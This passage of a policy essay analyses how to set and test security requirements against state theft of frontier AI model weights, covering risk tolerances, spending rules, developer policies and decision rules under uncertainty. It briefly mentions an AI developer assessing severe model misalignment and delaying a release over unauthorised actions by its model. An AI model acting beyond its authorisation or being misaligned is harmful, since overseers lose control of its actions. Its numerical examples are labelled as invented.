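An analyst who is unsure how often states will attempt theft should set a stricter limit on the success rate per attempt than the median suggests. The earlier simulation had a median of 2 attempts a year, with a 90% range of 0.5 to 8. If the analyst draws one value from that distribution and keeps it for all five years, meeting the 5% tolerance requires a success rate of about 0.37%, compared with 0.51% if the analyst uses the median. The limit is lower because the draws are occasionally very high.

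No red team could demonstrate a figure like 0.5% directly, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 600 failed attempts in a row. The developer therefore has to break the requirement into parts it can test.

### Dividing the allowance

The tolerance in the example allows about 0.01 thefts a year from all causes. A developer could divide that total among the routes an attacker might take. The shares and numbers of attempts here are invented.

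| Route | Allowed thefts per year | Attempts per year | Allowed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote break-in | 0.004 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Malicious insiders | 0.003 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Suppliers | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Routes nobody has listed | 0.002 | Unknown | None set |

The insider allowance is already demanding. The FAIR Institute's example of malicious insiders gives 0.025 losses a year, 2.5 times the allowance for all routes combined.

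Dividing the allowance this way also assumes that attackers won't switch routes. In this table, the limit on insider success is as high as 3% only because insiders rarely try. If a state service noticed that the insider route was 15 times as likely to work as a remote break-in, it could recruit employees instead. Two such attempts a year would produce an average of 0.06 thefts a year, six times the whole allowance. Routes open to the same attacker should therefore have roughly the same limit on success, even if some have rarely been used.

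Within one route, the developer can divide the allowed success rate among the steps. A remote break-in meets the 0.2% limit if attackers have a 20% chance of getting into the network, then a 10% chance of reaching the weights, then a 10% chance of copying them out. Showing with 95% confidence that the steps are within these limits requires 14, 29 and 29 failed attempts in a row, respectively, while testing the 0.2% limit directly requires about 1,500.

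Controls that share a weakness can push the probability of theft above the allowance. In the earlier Bayesian network, where three controls relied on one login system, attackers stole the weights 2.6% of the time. To reduce this to 0.2% by protecting the login system alone, the developer would have to cut the attackers' chance of controlling it from 5% to about 0.35%. Moving the alarm on outgoing transfers to a separate system would reduce the probability of theft to 0.34%, even if the alarm still failed 9.7% of the time. "Move the alarm to a separate system" is a more useful requirement than "reduce the probability of theft to 0.2%" because an engineer can act on it.

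### What a developer would choose to spend

A company may prefer to ask how much security is worth buying. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) argued that a firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. They proved that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to the probability of a breach, this amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the spending.

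The bound is simple to derive when each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Let E be the expected annual loss with no new spending. Spending z leaves an expected loss of E × exp(−kz), where k measures how well the spending works. The total cost, E × exp(−kz) + z, is lowest when

z = ln(kE) / k.

As a share of E, this is ln(kE) / (kE), which has a maximum of 1/e when kE = e. The firm should spend little if the spending works poorly, because it gets little for its money, and also if it works very well, because a small amount is enough.

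In the simulation, ordinary state operations cost the developer nearly $900 million a year on average, so the rule caps new spending at about $330 million. Suppose every $100 million halves the rate of theft. The developer would then do best to spend about $260 million, which would cut the rate from 0.33 thefts a year to 0.053 and leave a 23% chance of a theft within five years. Meeting the 5% tolerance would require halving the rate five times, at a cost of about $500 million, which a developer that considered only its own losses would not spend.

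The gap nearly disappears if losses to the public are counted. If each theft also did $10 billion of public harm, the best spending would be about $490 million, and the theft rate would fall to 0.011 a year, close to the tolerance. Under these assumptions, someone who sets a tolerance of 5% over five years is acting as if a theft would cost the public about $10 billion.

Gordon and Loeb assumed a risk-neutral firm making a single decision, with attackers who do not react to it. They explicitly excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, including much of what worries governments about weight theft. The 37% limit does not always hold even for ordinary firms, since Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other curves can justify spending half of the expected loss or more. Repeated halving is also an optimistic assumption, because a weakness that several controls share may leave a risk that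 more spending on those controls can't reduce.

### What developers and lawmakers require instead

The leading developers and the main laws specify the attackers a developer should stop or the measures it should take. They do not set a tolerable probability of weight theft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes recommendations for the whole industry that depend on what a model can do. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make "a strong argument" that theft of the weights won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts, or fully automate the work of large research teams, the policy recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic doesn't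 promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't, but it plans to maintain its existing protections and fund "moonshot" security research.

An earlier version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), went further. It described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels", but did not put a number on that risk tolerance. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument has some force for risks that any developer could cause, but it is weaker for theft, because a developer's security determines whether a state gets that developer's model, which may be the best one available.

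In its current policy, Anthropic sets numerical thresholds for what a model can do, but it has not set one for how likely the model is to be stolen. For example, one of the policy's tests for automated research is whether AI has helped to double the rate of progress, and another is whether models could replace the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from models with high capability. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not specify how small the probability of such harm must be. Its security requirements are practices such as access management, layered defences and independent audits. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) recommends a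 RAND security level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for help with serious cyberattacks to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to set a written security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The code also lists security measures, such as keeping a register of every device that stores the weights and checking the backgrounds of staff who could reach them. Under the code, developers can express their estimates of a model's risks as numerical ranges or in words such as "moderate".

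California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but lets them choose the standard of protection. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The HSE's benchmark also uses 50 deaths, but unlike the law it specifies a frequency. Developers must report thefts of weights that lead to death or injury. They would not have to report that a government had secretly copied a model if nobody was hurt, so the law will add little to the data on how often thefts happen.

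### Which insiders count

Naming attackers leaves room for dispute about who is included. Anthropic's current protections, which it calls ASL-3, do not cover attacks by "sophisticated insiders". Critics have pointed out that this group might include people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, some of whom work for its competitors. On their reading, tens or even hundreds of people outside Anthropic could have the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, and few readers of the policy would realise that it does not cover these people.

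An Anthropic employee disagreed in an online discussion, arguing that the protections should stop someone at a partner company who has physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. The employee added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded insider as a security incident. The critics doubted that the protections would stop a partner's executives or data-centre managers, and the discussion ended without agreement.

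The risk left out depends heavily on the size of the excluded group. Suppose each excluded person has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to steal the weights, and half of the attempts succeed. Thirty such people would produce 0.015 expected thefts a year, more than the earlier allowance of 0.01, and 300 would produce 0.15. A developer with a numerical tolerance would have to count these people, while one that only names the attackers its standard covers could leave them out and still meet that standard.

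### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with the matter put the companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

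Anthropic replied that RAND had conducted the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because reviewers without that access can't check how many people can copy the weights or whether an alarm works, and they could miss weaknesses as easily as strengths. The objection is much weaker evidence that Anthropic could stop a capable state, because the company doesn't claim that it could.

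Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes protections meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The protections aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use novel chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. The report lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The public version leaves out caveats on six of the ten and doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't use the list to estimate how often the controls would fail.

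The disagreement about SL3 may partly come from differing definitions. RAND's OC3 includes insiders, and SL3 should stop them, but Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore meet its own standard and still fall just short of RAND's.

In the FAIR example, stopping every criminal would also leave most of the modelled risk in place, lowering the annual probability of theft only from 27% to 23%.

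Anthropic expects securing model weights to get harder. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. The company also expects its measures against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive. Developers are responding partly by recruiting people who know how intelligence services work. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Such hires could improve a developer's estimates of theft risk as well as its defences.

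### Should the requirement be a number?

SaferAI, which ran two of the expert elicitations described earlier, argues that a developer cannot justify a safeguard against a risk it has not measured. A company can meaningfully say that SL3 is enough for its current model only after someone has decided how much risk is acceptable and estimated how much remains. In SaferAI's 2025 framework, developers first set a risk tolerance, then work out which capabilities would exceed it and how well the safeguards must perform. The order matters because a company that builds its safeguards first will be tempted to accept whatever risk remains.

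Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the problem SaferAI has in mind, because it rates risks in words. Its claims about dangerous behaviour by the company's models include that one kind of severe misalignment is "very unlikely" and that harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The company rates the resulting risk as low. Nobody can multiply those phrases or check the result. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on the blog thezvi, that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", which leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey".

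The usual reply is that people will be tempted to adjust the model until it meets a numerical limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01 thefts a year, and a developer's model assumes two attempts a year, each with a 0.8% chance of success. The result is 0.016 thefts a year, which fails. If the analyst lowers the assumed number of attempts to 1.2, the result is 0.0096, which passes, and no public evidence could show that 1.2 is wrong. This can happen without dishonesty, because someone who gets an unwelcome result will look harder for pessimistic assumptions to relax than for optimistic ones to tighten. Rae and colleagues' doubts about comparing calculated totals with a limit apply here too.

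But people can adjust standards written in words at least as easily as numerical ones. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed one of a developer's thresholds in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. Anthropic's August report came with revised thresholds for two of its risks. Revisions can be improvements, but when the standard is "a strong argument", a company can lower it without changing the wording. Release decisions rest on similar judgements. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a new model, mainly over misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. Its chief executive said the company might wait longer if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay was costly, which suggests that the judgement was sincere,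 but outsiders cannot know what would have satisfied the company.

Nuclear regulators use risk estimates without letting a single total decide everything. Under the US commission's guidance, reviewers judge a proposed licence change mainly by how much it would add to the plant's core-damage rate. They treat an increase of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year as very small, and consider larger increases, up to 1 in 100,000, only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000. Engineers must also keep several layers of defence and adequate safety margins, whatever the calculated risk. ALARP also reduces the reward for tuning an estimate to fall just under the limit, because the company must still take every reasonable precaution.

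A security requirement for weights could borrow from both. The developer would have to show, through tests by outside teams, that attackers of a named class succeed at each step no more often than the requirement allows. It would also have to keep its controls independent, and add any further control whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone other than the developer should choose the assumed number of attempts, since it is the easiest input to adjust and the hardest for a developer to know. Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. A government agency would be the natural choice to set this number, because it could consult classified records of state operations and publish only the figure that developers must use.

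## Whether precise probabilities matter when losses could be catastrophic

Two analysts could argue for months over whether states will try to steal a developer's weights twice a year or five times. They would be wasting their time if both figures called for the same protection. There is a simple argument that this is usually so when a theft could be catastrophic:

1. The theft of a frontier model could do enormous harm.
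2. When the possible harm is that large, a protective measure is worth its cost even if theft is unlikely.
3. Every credible estimate of the probability is above the level at which the measure pays.
4. The developer should therefore adopt the measure, whichever estimate is right.

The reasoning holds if the premises are true. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper on decision theory, calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected result is at least as good as the alternative's under every probability the decision-maker considers possible. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a conclusion of this kind about AI in general. Under most of the scenarios and assumptions in its model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

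### The break-even test

Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of theft. It pays if

annual chance of theft > cost / (share of the risk removed × loss).

In the earlier simulation of ordinary state operations, the annual chance of theft was between 2% and 68%, with an average of 22%, though all these figures are invented.

| Loss from a theft | Break-even annual chance | Compared with the range of 2% to 68% |
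|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 20% | Inside |
| $10 billion | 4% | Inside, near the bottom |
| $20 billion | 2% | At the bottom |
| $100 billion | 0.4% | Below |

If a theft would cause a $100 billion loss, someone who puts the probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 68% should both buy the measure. If the loss would be $2 billion, only the second should buy it, and at the average estimate of 22% the measure barely pays for itself.

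A single theft might cost a developer $2 billion in lost sales and repairs, and cause $100 billion in total losses once harm to other people is included. A government that counted the total could require the security measure without settling the probability of theft, but a developer that counted only its own losses would still need to know that probability.

The $100 billion average loss is also an estimate, and it assumes that about 10% of thefts lead to a $1 trillion disaster. If the true share is 0.1%, the average loss is only about $3 billion, including the developer's $2 billion, and the break-even chance of theft rises to 13%. The analysts may therefore end up arguing about the chance that a theft leads to disaster instead of the chance of theft.

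The break-even chance also depends on how well the measure works. If attackers can easily switch to another route, the measure might remove 5% of the risk instead of half. The break-even chance for a $100 billion loss would then be 4%, which is back inside the range.

Even if all the premises hold, they show only that the developer should do something. Suppose it can buy a series of measures, each costing $200 million a year and halving the remaining chance of theft. If a theft would cost $100 billion, the developer should stop buying measures once the chance falls below 0.4%. That takes three measures, at $600 million a year, if the chance starts at 2%, and eight, at $1.6 billion a year, if it starts at 68%.

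### Choices that depend on the probability

Moving from SL4 to SL5 would cost far more than $200 million, mostly because it would slow research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, describes what SL5 might involve. A developer would keep its weights in enclaves, each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed code could run there. Any transfer above a set data limit would have to use encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

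Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that this kind of delay matters more than the direct expense. A company with close competitors could not accept a measure that slowed its research or products by, say, 50%.

Suppose SL5 would cost a developer $20 billion a year in lost progress, about 30% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose it would also remove 80% of the risk that remains at SL4, and that this risk is still between 2% and 68% a year. With a $100 billion loss, SL5 breaks even when the annual risk at SL4 is 20 / (0.8 × 100) = 25%, which is well inside the range and slightly above the average. The cheap measure was an easy choice at this loss, but whether SL5 is worth its cost depends on where in the range the risk falls.

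A developer that counted only its own $2 billion loss would reject SL5 even if theft were certain, because SL5 would cost $20 billion and save $1.6 billion. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, argues that strong security requires coordination because a company that adopted SL5 alone would become less competitive.

Deciding whether to build a model at all is a similar problem. If a model is worth $30 billion to its developer and customers, and its theft would do $100 billion of harm, building it is worthwhile only if the chance of theft over its useful life is below 30%.

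Ranking security measures depends on relative probabilities. Suppose two measures cost the same, and one halves thefts by insiders while the other halves thefts by remote attackers. If both kinds of theft do equal harm, the developer should start with the measure against the more likely kind. It can do this without knowing the total probability of theft or the size of the loss.

The argument that precise probabilities don't matter is stronger for deciding when to start preparing. Secure buildings and specialised hardware take years to plan, so Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029. According to AI Lab Watch, completing the whole process in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that might eventually need the top two security levels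 to start planning the slow items now.

If the annual chance of theft turned out to be 40%, SL5 in the example would save $32 billion a year and cost $20 billion, a net gain of $12 billion a year. Being ready 18 months sooner would then be worth $18 billion. If the preparation costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile as long as the developer has more than about a 6% chance of facing that level of risk. People who disagree about adopting SL5 could therefore still agree to prepare for it.

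### What a better estimate is worth

A better estimate is worth getting only if it could change a decision. Economists calculate the value of information as the expected result of deciding after learning it, minus the expected result of deciding without it.

Suppose the developer thinks the annual chance of theft is equally likely to be 4% or 40%, which averages 22%, and could find out which is right.

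| Choice | Loss counted | Net gain at 4% | Net gain at 40% | Best choice now | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million measure | $100 billion | $1.8 billion | $19.8 billion | Adopt | $0 |
| $200 million measure | $2 billion | −$160 million | $200 million | Adopt | $80 million |
| SL5 | $100 billion | −$16.8 billion | $12 billion | Stay at SL4 | $6 billion |

In the second row, adopting the measure now gains $20 million on average. A developer that first found out the probability of theft would adopt the measure only if it was 40%, which would raise the average gain to $100 million, so the information is worth $80 million. In the first row, the information is worth nothing because the developer would adopt the measure either way.

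Real information is less reliable. The most useful might be a classified briefing on how often states target AI developers. If the briefing gave the right figure 80% of the time, it would be worth about $3.1 billion to someone deciding whether to move to SL5. If it were right 55% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because even a reported figure of 40% would be too unreliable to justify moving to SL5.

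### Choosing without a precise probability

The developer may be unable to get such information, and may have no good reason to treat 4% and 40% as equally likely. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* (1989) sets out a worst-case rule. The decision-maker considers a set of probabilities, finds the lowest expected result for each option, and picks the option whose lowest expected result is best. Unlike a test that requires one option to be better under every probability, this rule gives an answer even when different probabilities favor different options.

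In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts start with plans. They test each plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and try to improve it. They often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

In Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, the decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error in the best estimate while still meeting that minimum. Critics such as Moshe Sniedovich object that the analysis starts from an estimate that may be worthless and works outwards from it.

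The precautionary principle is looser. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Weight theft is irreversible, since nobody can recall a copied file, but deciding whether a measure is cost-effective still requires the break-even test.

The next table applies the worst-case rule to the SL5 decision, along with a regret rule that picks the option with the smallest possible regret. The loss is $100 billion, and the chance of theft at SL4 is between 2% and 68%.

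| Annual cost of SL5 | Break-even chance | Using the 22% average | Regret rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 12.5% | SL5 | SL5 | SL5 |
| $20 billion | 25% | SL4 | SL5 | SL5 |
| $40 billion | 50% | SL4 | SL4 | SL5 |
| $60 billion | 75% | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

The two rules give different answers when SL5 costs $40 billion. In the worst case, the chance of theft at SL4 is 68% and the expected loss is $68 billion. At SL5 the total is $53.6 billion, which is the $40 billion cost plus $13.6 billion in remaining risk, so the worst-case rule selects SL5. But if the true chance at SL4 is 2%, a developer that chooses SL5 will be $38.4 billion worse off than at SL4. The largest possible regret from staying at SL4 is $14.4 billion, so the regret rule selects SL4.

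In this example, an analyst using the regret rule in effect compares the break-even chance with the middle of the range, 35%, while one using the worst-case rule compares it with the top, 68%. Both rules still depend on probabilities, because someone has to choose the ends of the range. If the analyst lowered the top from 68% to 45%, the worst-case rule would no longer favour SL5 at $40 billion. For a measure this expensive, the regret rule seems more sensible, since the worst-case rule uses only the top of the range.

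### Weitzman's dismal theorem

With heavy-tailed losses, the expected loss in these calculations may be infinite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this problem can arise even when the underlying distribution has thin tails. In its simplest form, the argument goes like this:

1. The logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but nobody knows its standard deviation.
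2. People estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for their uncertainty about it, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. With ten observations, a result five standard deviations below the average becomes more than 1,000 times as likely.
3. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the standard formula, its value rises exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, while the probability of such low consumption falls much more slowly.
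4. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, however many observations people have.

Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that people should give up almost everything they have to insure against disaster. Weitzman avoided the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below a floor, which depends on how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. If they value survival at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and if they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. The results can depend heavily on the value people place on survival, which nobody knows.

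The same thing can happen with losses from weight theft. The earlier simulation used a lognormal distribution and treated its spread as known. If an analyst had instead estimated the spread from ten past thefts, with no other information to limit it, the expected loss would have been infinite until someone chose a cap.

Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), illustrates the issue with a building code. Planners who consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. As they include rarer and stronger earthquakes, in many cases the distance barely changes, or it grows and then levels off. Under the dismal theorem it would keep growing, so there would be no best distance. A developer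 could run the same check by adding rarer and worse thefts to its risk model and seeing whether its choice of controls stops changing.

Nordhaus also looked for evidence of tails heavy enough to make the theorem apply. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated a Pareto exponent of about 4.2 for severe falls in output and about 2.4 for the very worst. With an exponent of 3, the infinite result would hold only if people's risk aversion were at least 4 (Weitzman suggested 2), which is higher than economists normally observe. But most of the worst falls came from wars and turmoil in commodity prices, so they are weak evidence about how bad an unprecedented event could be.

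A more useful criticism for security decisions is that the theorem includes no policies. Nordhaus points out that the worst asteroid strikes, however terrible, would not affect the choice of policy if nobody could prevent them. Similarly, disasters that a state could soon cause with its own model should have little influence on how much a developer spends on security.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already accepted that analysts can easily remove the infinite expected loss by cutting off the tail of the distribution. The answer then depends on how they cut it off, and there is no agreed method. Weitzman also doubted that people could safely wait to learn more, because about 35% of emitted carbon dioxide is still in the air a century later. The same concern applies to stolen weights, which are just as hard to take back.

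Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a decision. Two officials could disagree about weight theft in the same way. Both might accept a 10% chance of theft but want very different levels of security, because only one thinks the analysis should include a trillion-dollar disaster.

### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

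If every possible disaster counts, a tiny probability can seem to justify any cost. Nordhaus notes that, under the standard formula for utility, society should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10⁻²⁰. The break-even test can go wrong in the same way. If the loss is $100 trillion, the $200 million measure pays for itself at an annual chance of 0.0004%, and almost any other control would pass the test too.

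Putting a large but finite value on survival avoids the worst of this. On Jones's figures, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head but still finite. Shulman and Thornley criticise an argument for protecting future generations because it implies that people today should bear extreme costs to reduce existential risk. They find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to reduce the risk of catastrophes than governments do now.

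Even the bottom of the simulated range for the probability of theft is 2% a year, but the case for protecting weights may still depend on a tiny probability that a theft leads to catastrophe. A modelled probability that small mostly reflects the analyst's confidence in the model. When the assumed loss is so large that every control passes the break-even test, the test can't help the developer choose among them. The developer should instead compare how much risk each control removes per dollar, and do the same for measures unrelated to theft.

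### When security adds risks of its own

Strong security could also make some catastrophes more likely. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that security strong enough to stop state attackers would slow safety research, perhaps more than other AI research. Much of the most promising safety work consists of experiments on the most powerful models, and letting many people run these experiments greatly increases the risk of theft. The post still considers the security worth the slowdown.

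Weak security can also harm safety research. AI Lab Watch argues that if thieves could immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer could not put much effort into safety without falling behind them.

Another risk is concentrated control. In a closed facility where each team sees only part of the work, few people can tell what a model is doing or how the company's leaders are using it. That would make it easier for a small group to misuse a very powerful model. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may require government help with vetting staff. That help could move some of the control to the state without making it less concentrated.

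These risks weaken the argument that precise probabilities are irrelevant, because catastrophe is possible with or without SL5. Suppose SL5 lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion theft by 20 percentage points, which reduces the expected annual loss by $20 billion. If it also raises the annual chance of a $1 trillion accident or abuse of power by two points, the added expected loss cancels that benefit. The choice then depends on two poorly known probabilities, and someone could cite the precautionary principle for or against SL5.

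The conflict is less severe for weights than for secrets. Brundage points out that almost no use of a model, even by the company's own researchers, requires direct access to its weights. A developer can therefore limit what leaves its servers while still letting many people run experiments, although research on a model's internal workings may need more access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting secrets restricts daily work more broadly. A strict limit on outgoing data is therefore worthwhile at a much lower probability of theft than a rule against researchers discussing their methods with colleagues.
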